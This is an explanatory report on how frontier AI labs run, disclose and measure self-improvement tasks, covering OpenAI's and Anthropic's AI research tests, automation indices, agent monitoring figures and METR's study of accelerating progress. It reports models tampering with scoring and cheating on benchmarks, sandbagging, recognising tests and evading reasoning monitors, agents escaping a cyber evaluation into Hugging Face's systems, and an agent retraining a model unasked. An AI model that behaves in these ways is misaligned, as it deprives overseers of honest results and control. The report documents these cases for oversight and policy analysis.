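# Self-improvement and money-making tasks in frontier AI development, and how they are disclosed

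## How evaluation, training and internal use differ

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, set those models long tasks before the public can use them. Some tasks test a model, some train it, and some are ordinary work that the company wants done. In a self-improvement task, the model tries to improve an AI system or make it cheaper or faster to train. Money-making tasks are scored by profit, balance or income, in simulation or with real money. Skill at self-improvement affects how fast AI development can go, and skill at making money affects how far an AI system could operate without a person to fund it.

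Outsiders learn about self-improvement and money-making tasks mainly from what AI companies choose to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, especially those used only inside a company. The questions are how often labs run these tasks and why, which runs they must disclose to anyone outside the company, and whether the law should require more. Answering them has to start with identifying the kind of run, because a test, a training exercise and real work can look identical on a screen.

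### From raw data to a released model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers show the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a base model. A base model can continue a text, but it has no tools and nobody has yet given it a goal.

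Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or let it produce answers and reward the better ones, which is called reinforcement learning. The reward can be based on human preferences or, where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, on an automatic test. According to the same report, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Scored tasks therefore shape a model's abilities more than they did before.

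During post-training, the model also receives tools, such as a terminal, a browser or an email account, and goals to pursue with them. It then works as an agent, meaning a model that acts in steps through tools with little or no human help between steps. A run is one execution of a task by one or more agents, from the first instruction until the work stops.

*ARISE* (2026), a paper on training agents, sets out the procedure in general form. A task *x* consists of an instruction, an environment to act in and the available tools. At each step the agent has before it the history of the run so far, and it either writes a text or calls a tool. The environment returns an observation, for instance the output of a program. When the run ends, a verifier examines the whole record of actions and observations, τ, and returns a reward *R*(*x*, τ) for how well the agent completed the task. Training adjusts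 the weights θ so as to raise the average reward:

$$\max_{\theta} J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,\tau)\right]$$

Here *D* is the pool of tasks, and *P*θ is the distribution of behaviour on a task for a model with weights θ. The formula scores behaviour only by its reward, so training strengthens whatever raises the reward, including behaviour the task's designers did not intend. A training environment is a task with tools and an automatic score that developers use to train a model in this way.

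This kind of training makes many small updates to a model's weights, and developers save copies along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that they can test, use or discard. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 1,516 environments and testing its checkpoints during training. The share of test tasks the model passed rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by the fortieth step and stayed in that range, a gain too small to rule out chance. Meanwhile, the reward on the training tasks kept rising. A rising training score may simply mean that the model fits its training tasks more closely, so developers also need tests that they keep separate from training.

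An evaluation measures a model without changing it. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, and outside testers sometimes take part. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of both models before their release in April 2025. Such a result describes the checkpoint tested, and later training may have altered the model that customers received.

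Internal use is a developer's use of its own model for real work. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies run their most advanced models only in-house for weeks or months before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI introduced internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model first had to pass tests of whether it keeps to what people have authorised, and a failure could block internal use. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Astra's training was also the first in which OpenAI had other models play a significant supervising role, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

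Release comes last, so before customers use a model, it has already used tools and pursued goals in training environments, in evaluations and often in the lab's daily work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models stay inside a company for their whole lifetime. Release can also be partial. Shortly before Astra launched, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities first.

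### One task, three purposes

The instruction "make this small model train faster" is already the basis of a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test by giving an agent the code of one record and asking it to reproduce the next record. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it gives a similar problem to each model it releases, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance.

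The same contest can serve as a training environment. The baseline in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) was ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on how long the small model took to reach the target accuracy on eight chips. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a larger-scale variant. A model proposed 128 ideas for better training code at a time, and each idea ran on eight chips, so 1,024 chips worked in parallel to score one batch. The reward was one divided by the small model's error, or zero if the code crashed. The average reward rose during training, but the highest reward did not.

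The instruction becomes real work when an engineer gives it to an agent with the lab's own training code and then adopts the faster version. A related task, repairing failed training jobs, has been documented in evaluation, training and internal use, though at different organisations.

- OpenAI tests its models on it. An evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, supplied code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and asked for the cause, according to the system card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).
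- *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a public environment in which an agent diagnoses and corrects a broken training configuration. It has 1,200 tasks for training and a separate set of 236 for testing.
- OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run of Codex itself. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite this as an example of what labs already say in public about internal use.

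Evaluation, training and internal use differ in whether the score changes the model and whether anyone uses the result. The task itself shows neither. The technical report on *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a model trained with openly available environments, notes that the same code can run an environment for training or for evaluation. An outsider with all of a task's files therefore still could not tell which of these two purposes a lab had used it for.

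How much harm a faulty score can do also depends on what the task is used for. When METR tested o3 on a task that asks for a faster chip program, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by rewriting the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. In an evaluation, tampering makes the result wrong, but people can correct it afterwards, as METR did by counting such attempts as zero. In a training environment, undetected tampering would be rewarded, and training would make it more likely. In a real job, the lab would end up with code that only appears to be fast. Scoring faults are also easy to introduce. An early version of the environment for repairing training jobs leaked its answers through the task descriptions, so a simple keyword rule got a perfect score of 1.000. After the developers closed the leak, the same rule got 0.296.

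### Four questions for classifying a run

Readers can classify any run by its goal, whether it changes the model, whether its setting is simulated or real, and whether the model is released.

The goal is the result the agent is instructed to achieve and scored on, such as a faster training program or a larger bank balance. The lab's reason for starting the run is separate, and may only be curiosity about how well the agent will do.

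Whether a run changes the model depends on how the score is used, and a lab can keep an evaluation's records and train on them months later. The order of events also matters, because good results on a test mean less if the model has already trained on similar tasks. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built only after training was complete. Some procedures rely heavily on scores without changing the model's weights. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), for example, a model proposes improvements to training code, a program tests them, and the results guide the search for further ideas, which produces better code.

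A setting is real if the agent's actions reach people, money or systems outside the task. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a fully simulated setting, a few hundred lines of code that imitate the office software of the company Atlassian. A program scores the agent's tool calls in less than a second, and no live system is involved. Self-improvement tasks are harder to classify, because even a test uses real chips and produces real code. Such a test counts as simulated as long as its output stays inside the test. Designers can also be wrong about how closed a setting is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, the incident mainly involved difficult problems from a hacking benchmark.

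A developer may release one version of a model but not another. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that companies often work internally with "helpful-only" versions, which are built to comply with any request. That paper counts a system as internally deployed only if nobody outside the developer can use it. Charnock and colleagues reject this limit because it leaves out public models that do sensitive work inside a lab. They count a model as internally deployed if it carries out "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. The broadest definition counts any real work a model does for its own developer, so it includes models that meet either of the other two definitions. It also covers work done with the publicly available GPT-6.2 Sol, which many OpenAI employees use as their default model, according to the company's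 *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Three invented runs illustrate the differences. None of them describes a real event.

In Run A, a lab puts an unreleased checkpoint in an isolated computing cluster and asks it to make a small model train faster. Staff record the speed-up and throw the code away. In Run B, a lab gives an internal agent real money and internet access and tells it to make a profit. Only employees can use the underlying model. In Run C, a model in post-training manages a simulated business with imaginary customers and suppliers, and its final balance is the reward.

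| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Faster model training | Profit | Profit |
| Does the run change the model? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the setting simulated or real? | Simulated | Real | Simulated |
| Is the model released? | No | No | No |
| Purpose | Evaluation | Internal use | Training environment |

Small changes can move a run from one column to another. If an engineer copies the code from Run A into the lab's own training program, the evaluation also becomes internal use. Run B can hurt strangers immediately, yet it may fall outside the definition used by Charnock and colleagues, because running a business doesn't necessarily affect AI research. Nobody can lose money in Run C, but whatever the model learns about dealing with customers and rivals stays in its weights and can reach the public when the lab releases it.

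### System cards, risk reports and capability thresholds

A lab that wants to tell the public about such runs usually has two places to do so, a system card and a risk report. A lab publishes a system card with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. The card for GPT-6 Astra appeared on the day of release and was revised on three later dates in September 2026. It has sections on training, internal deployment and many separate evaluations, and is arranged by model and type of risk rather than as a log of runs. A risk report is a lab's periodic account of the risks of its models, including models that only its own staff use. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, several recent laws and codes call for a report on internal use, which describes the safeguards in place and the risks that remain.

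A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. OpenAI says its purpose is to spot progress in dangerous abilities and plan the company's response. The framework sets a High and a Critical level for each of several abilities, including AI self-improvement. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of them. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for hacking, and the framework then required safeguards for use inside OpenAI too, so a threshold can bind a lab before any customer has access. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement, according to the card that Mowshowitz quotes. That statement covers only released models, so a model in internal use may have reached the level earlier.

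## Tests of whether a model can do AI research

AI companies test whether their models can do AI research, and they publish part of the results. OpenAI does this in its system cards, and the card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, lists four such tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives about eleven pages to self-improvement, as many as to hacking or to biological and chemical risks. OpenAI judged that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did.

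### The five tests for GPT-6.2 Astra

Mowshowitz quotes the card's descriptions of five tests, which OpenAI divides into an Initial Stage and a Secondary Stage.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Read the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Identifying the cause of the failure |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation, for an OpenAI chip | Running faster than a reference program with the same output |
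| NanoGPT | Secondary | Train a small language model from scratch | Reaching a set level of prediction accuracy in less time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Give an already trained language model further training | Better results on a specified task, within a fixed budget of time and computing |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train and refine a model on data from a machine-learning competition | Accurate predictions on examples the model has not seen, ranked against reference solutions |

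Both Initial Stage tests require a short piece of work, either a diagnosis or a kernel. In all three Secondary Stage tests, the agent must train another model, so it has to plan experiments, read the results and decide what to try next.

OpenAI replaced most of its tests within a year. The four in the GPT-5.2 card were OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. OpenAI PRs asked a model to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff, PaperBench asked it to replicate published research papers, and OPQA asked it to explain problems that had delayed OpenAI's projects. Of the four, only MLE-Bench was among the five tests used in November 2026, and in a revised form. Another of the five, Internal Research Debugging, resembles OPQA. Readers therefore have no consistent set of scores to compare from 2025 to the High rating.

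The tests also differ in how much a model could rely on remembered answers. MLE-Bench takes its problems from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website where many entrants publish their solutions. The winning programs of the NanoGPT speedrun are also public. A model may have read both during pre-training. Logs from OpenAI's failed experiments are private, and there is probably little public code for OpenAI's own chip, so memory is a less likely explanation for high scores on the two Initial Stage tests. People outside OpenAI would also find these scores harder to check, because they have neither the logs nor the chip.

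### How the NanoGPT test works

In the public speedrun, an entrant starts with a working program that trains a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The entrant may change the small model's structure, the method for updating its weights and how the calculations run on the chips, but may not use other training text. The clock stops when the small model's error on text it has not trained on falls to 3.28.

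That error is called the cross-entropy loss. For each token, a word or part of a word, the small model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over *N* tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A loss of 3.28 means the small model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens (*e*^3.28 ≈ 26.6).

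The first program in the contest took 45 minutes. By the end of 2025, entrants had brought the time below three minutes through hundreds of small decisions. Two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses, so entrants have to repeat a run often enough to show that luck is an unlikely explanation for the result.

In their version for agents, Zhao and colleagues do not score the raw time. They compare the agent's time, *t*ₐ, with the record it started from, *t*₁, and the next human record, *t*₂:

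$$F = \frac{t_1 - t_a}{t_1 - t_2}$$

Suppose one record is 10 minutes and the next is 8. An agent that cuts the time to 9 minutes scores 0.5, because it recovered half of the human improvement. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that beats the next record scores more than 1. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints.

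A speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing the starting program. An agent that starts from the 45-minute program could reach a 15-fold speed-up by recalling what others have published. If it starts from the current record, even a 2% gain requires something that no entrant has yet submitted. Two labs that both report "NanoGPT" results may therefore be measuring different skills.

Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra's NanoGPT result a "huge jump" and takes it as a sign of how quickly a model can go from little help on a task to a lot. That fits the weak results of 2025, but a jump on this test could come from better ideas, better recall of public records or trying more variations, and we can't tell which from the final time alone.

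PostTrainBench Lite sets a different kind of limit. It shares its name with PostTrainBench, a public benchmark that gives an agent ten hours on a single H100 chip to improve a small base model, using whatever data and training method it chooses. The public benchmark's developers caught some agents training on the test questions, or downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Both raise the score without showing any skill at post-training, so the test depends on its rules and the checks on them as much as on the time limit.

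### What the High rating means

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places a model at the High level if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. To reach the Critical level, a model must be able to do AI research by itself or speed up progress between model generations fivefold for several months.

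None of the five tests directly measures whether a model can do AI research. An assistant who finds bugs, speeds up code and trains small models would be useful, but how useful depends on how much of a researcher's week goes into such work. Someone has to judge whether a model with a given set of scores would be a good research engineer. Mowshowitz does not think the tests give a great picture alone, but he considers them good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally.

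The smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, shows how much depends on this judgement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that the two models have the same ratings for hacking and for biology and chemistry, and differ only on self-improvement. Yet OpenAI's launch announcement puts Sol within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. Mowshowitz also finds a very small gap between them on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, although other tests show substantial differences. Astra may be better at research in ways that programming tests miss. The two models may also lie close together on either side of the threshold, so that a small difference in ability gives them different ratings. A company could run several copies of Sol for the price of one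 Astra, and a rating based on single models does not account for that.

Besides speed, OpenAI is concerned that a model doing research at this level could corrupt the work on which later decisions rest. The card says it might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, put security holes into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. OpenAI says such contributions may look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but could weaken future models' safety measures if automated checks and human reviewers miss them. Research agents might also obtain passwords or model weights and run without permission. OpenAI says it has responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening the isolation of internal training and evaluation. Mowshowitz doubts that these steps would be enough when it mattered most.

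OpenAI staff used GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so the company had a model with these abilities in use before 17 November. OpenAI's claim that it was the "first" covers only released models. The claim therefore rules out GPT-6 Astra, but an unreleased model could have had these abilities earlier.

### When a model knows that it is being tested

Scores support a rating only if the model tries its best and doesn't deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in tests where researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

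Nobody has shown that either model sandbagged on the self-improvement tests. The suspicion comes from biology tests, where OpenAI's results suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. Different test questions could also explain some of the difference.

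Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it gives no reason to doubt that Astra's self-improvement rating belongs at High or above. A finding that a model is below a threshold, as with Sol, is less certain, because a capable model could get the same result by holding back. Cheating, by contrast, can make a weak model look strong. A lab therefore has to rule out sandbagging before it uses test scores to justify lighter safeguards, and rule out cheating before it uses them to claim rapid progress.

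### Anthropic's training-code test

By Anthropic's own figures, the speed-up on its training-code task rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A training job that takes an hour would finish in about 20 minutes with the first speed-up and about 69 seconds with the second.

This record is easier to interpret than OpenAI's, because OpenAI changed its tests. But it still concerns one well-defined problem with a clear score, where an agent can try many variations and keep the best. A skilled person with several more days might also find much larger gains than in a first attempt, so the figure of 52 does not mean the model is 52 times as good as a researcher.

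Several of Anthropic's other tests have become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic can no longer use these tests to show that a model is safely below a threshold, so it needs other evidence about whether the model could replace a researcher.

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and none believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. People who work with a model every day see weaknesses that a short test misses, such as losing track of a long project or misjudging which result matters. But the sample is small, the respondents work for the company whose model they are judging, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey.

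METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found in May that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion on automated research. This finding leaves open whether the conclusion was right. If a lab's tests have saturated, its model may well be below a threshold without the lab being able to demonstrate it.

### Component tasks and open-ended self-improvement

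All the tests described so far set tasks that are only parts of AI research. People choose the problem, supply the starting material and decide how to score the result. In open-ended self-improvement, an AI system would have to decide what is worth improving, design the experiments, judge whether the results are valid and use them to build a better system, which would then repeat the process.

A simple calculation shows why success on a component can translate into a modest gain overall. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that a component takes up, and *s* the factor by which an agent speeds it up. The whole project then becomes faster by the factor

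$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose training code accounts for half of a project's time. A 3-fold speed-up of that half makes the whole project 1.5 times as fast, and a 52-fold speed-up makes it 1.96 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

The formula treats the work itself as fixed, which may understate the effect. If an experiment takes a minute instead of an hour, researchers can try ideas they would have dismissed as too slow to test. Agents may also get better at several components at once, leaving little slow work to hold the project back. The five OpenAI tests cover debugging, chip programs, pre-training and post-training, which make up a fair part of the technical work of building a model. They leave out choosing a research direction and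 noticing that a test measures the wrong thing.

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", as reported in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Two months later, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating. The rating is consistent with that statement because High describes a very good assistant, and full autonomy belongs to the Critical level.

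It is less clear from OpenAI's published tests how the company would recognise that next level. The table of contents of its November card lists tests of the Critical level for biology and hacking, but for self-improvement it lists only tests of the High level and "additional informational assessments". Tests of the Critical level in self-improvement would be difficult to build, because whoever sets a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score has already answered many of the questions that an autonomous researcher would have to answer.

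Tests that begin with an instruction also provide little evidence of what a model does without one. In a September 2026 test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for security risks, an agent retrained a model without being told to.

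## AI research that models carry out inside the labs

Labs test each new model's skill at AI research, but their staff also use models for AI research every day. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at any one time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made that month. Some of the agents may have been working on products rather than AI models, but the volume is so large that everyday use probably accounts for far more of the self-improvement activity labs have described than the tests in their system cards do.

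Code is the most visible part of this work. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of the code Claude writes had become the company's bottleneck. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, several frontier labs report that AI generates most of their new code. But the share of code written by AI doesn't show who directed the work, because a model can write the code whether an engineer specifies every function or just gives an agent a goal.

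### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale of six automation levels, AL0 to AL5, from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

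| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct the work closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

AL1 and AL2 lie between no involvement and collaboration. At AL3, an engineer might ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to rewrite one part of a training program, read the result and then ask for the next part. At AL4, the engineer might ask Claude to find out why a training run is slow and fix it. The engineer would then check the outcome.

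Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, which means a person still closely directed most of the work. Anthropic found no area of its R&D at AL5.

A fairly small gain in ability could account for much of the rise. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a slightly more reliable model could have moved them all to AL4 within months.

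Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overrate what another model contributed, or accept an agent's claim that it succeeded. Written records may also favour agents, because an agent's work leaves a transcript, while researchers may settle the main question in a conversation that nobody writes down. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant bias would distort the 26% more than it would distort the rise.

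Labs have no standard method for such ratings, so 26% at another company might mean something different. The figure also doesn't measure how important the work is. Claude could lead a quarter of the work but account for much less than a quarter of the progress if people still make the most important decisions.

Anthropic estimates that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI R&D. The share was about 12% for AI-driven R&D, so most of the computing power that agents used for research went to something other than safety. Anthropic describes these estimates as conservative and points out that safety research can take a lot of people's time without much computing.

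### How people supervise 30,000 agents

Work at AL4 is supposed to have a human supervisor, but there are so many agents that software has to do most of the watching. An automatic monitor checks every action on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August, it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

Another system examines the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand, for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. By these figures, human reviewers see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. The figures don't include any checks that engineers may make on the work of agents they instructed.

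Anthropic has found that human review of code is slow, and the delay matters more as agents improve. A lab in a hurry therefore has a reason to hand the checking to models too. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who gained control of such an agent could subtly influence the AI systems the lab builds next.

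### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities.

Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help, and possibly far fewer.

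The intern would probably fall between AL3 and AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, depending on how much help people gave. The two announcements don't show which company has automated more, because OpenAI describes the kind of task its system can do, while Anthropic estimates how much of its work falls into each category. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that goal.

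### METR's study of Anthropic

We can't tell from a share of work or a job title whether models are improving faster because they carry out AI research. METR investigated this question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and documents on autonomous research, and they held about 15 interviews. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

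The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

$$a = \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *g* is the number of points gained per year, and *a* is the acceleration. METR estimated *a* at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's score had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by about 19, and plausibly by anything from 15 to 28.

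In a broader judgement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. A year's work would produce less than four extra months of progress at the old rate if the figure were 1.3, and two extra years if it were 3.

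### Why the unreleased models matter

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published a lower estimate, an acceleration of 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them are called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

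The three additional models matter because the most recent results are the ones that distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. If a lab makes one unusually good model and then continues at its old rate, its scores will be higher but will rise no faster than before. If the lab has doubled its pace, each later model will be further above the old trend than the one before it.

Mowshowitz thinks that, once internal models are included, it is untenable to argue that progress jumped only at Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and otherwise continued at about the same rate. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this, he thinks. Outsiders could therefore have examined every released model and missed the acceleration. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall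 understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR had doubts because each further improvement in a model tends to be harder to find, and because much of the past progress came from more computing power, which a lab can't get just by having more agents.

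### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power may still have grown a great deal, but growth at the same rate as before would not explain why progress sped up.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it regards this number as very uncertain. If it means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, rather than the estimated 1.9 times.

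Separating AI's contribution from other causes depends on judgement, because nobody can observe an otherwise identical Anthropic whose staff work without AI. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Better research ideas or new staff could raise test scores as much as better agents could, and public readers can't tell these causes apart without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

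The index may also be misleading because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at work where success is a matter of opinion. METR adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. However, the index has sometimes understated how quickly models' practical effects grew, and further automation could speed up research again.

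METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms would hold up progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times during the study as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that contains its capability thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the policy and the November report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

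### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures than METR. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Under the Amdahl's law formula from the previous section, a project would go only about 1.8 times as fast if staff did half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed.

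Self-reported gains from AI also depend on what people think they are estimating. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to questions about the value of the work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because someone might use an agent to make ten charts in the time one used to take, even if the tenth adds little. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

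Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment, but it doesn't measure whether the code is good or concise. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to calculate what this would imply for a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code was still as good and as concise as before 2025. Under that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output in every model.

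Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and the assumption about code is questionable. If agents need twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times the code is only four times the work. Even a correct estimate of a researcher's output would not show how fast models improve, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and may have fewer good ideas left to try.

### Who decides what to research

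An agent that finishes a task without help may still be far from the open-ended self-improvement described earlier, though news reports often call this kind of work "autonomous". Sarma and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors.

The labs' own accounts are consistent with that finding. At AL4, Claude still starts from a person's prompt, and people at OpenAI decide what the research intern works on. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their R&D mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous contributions. According to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

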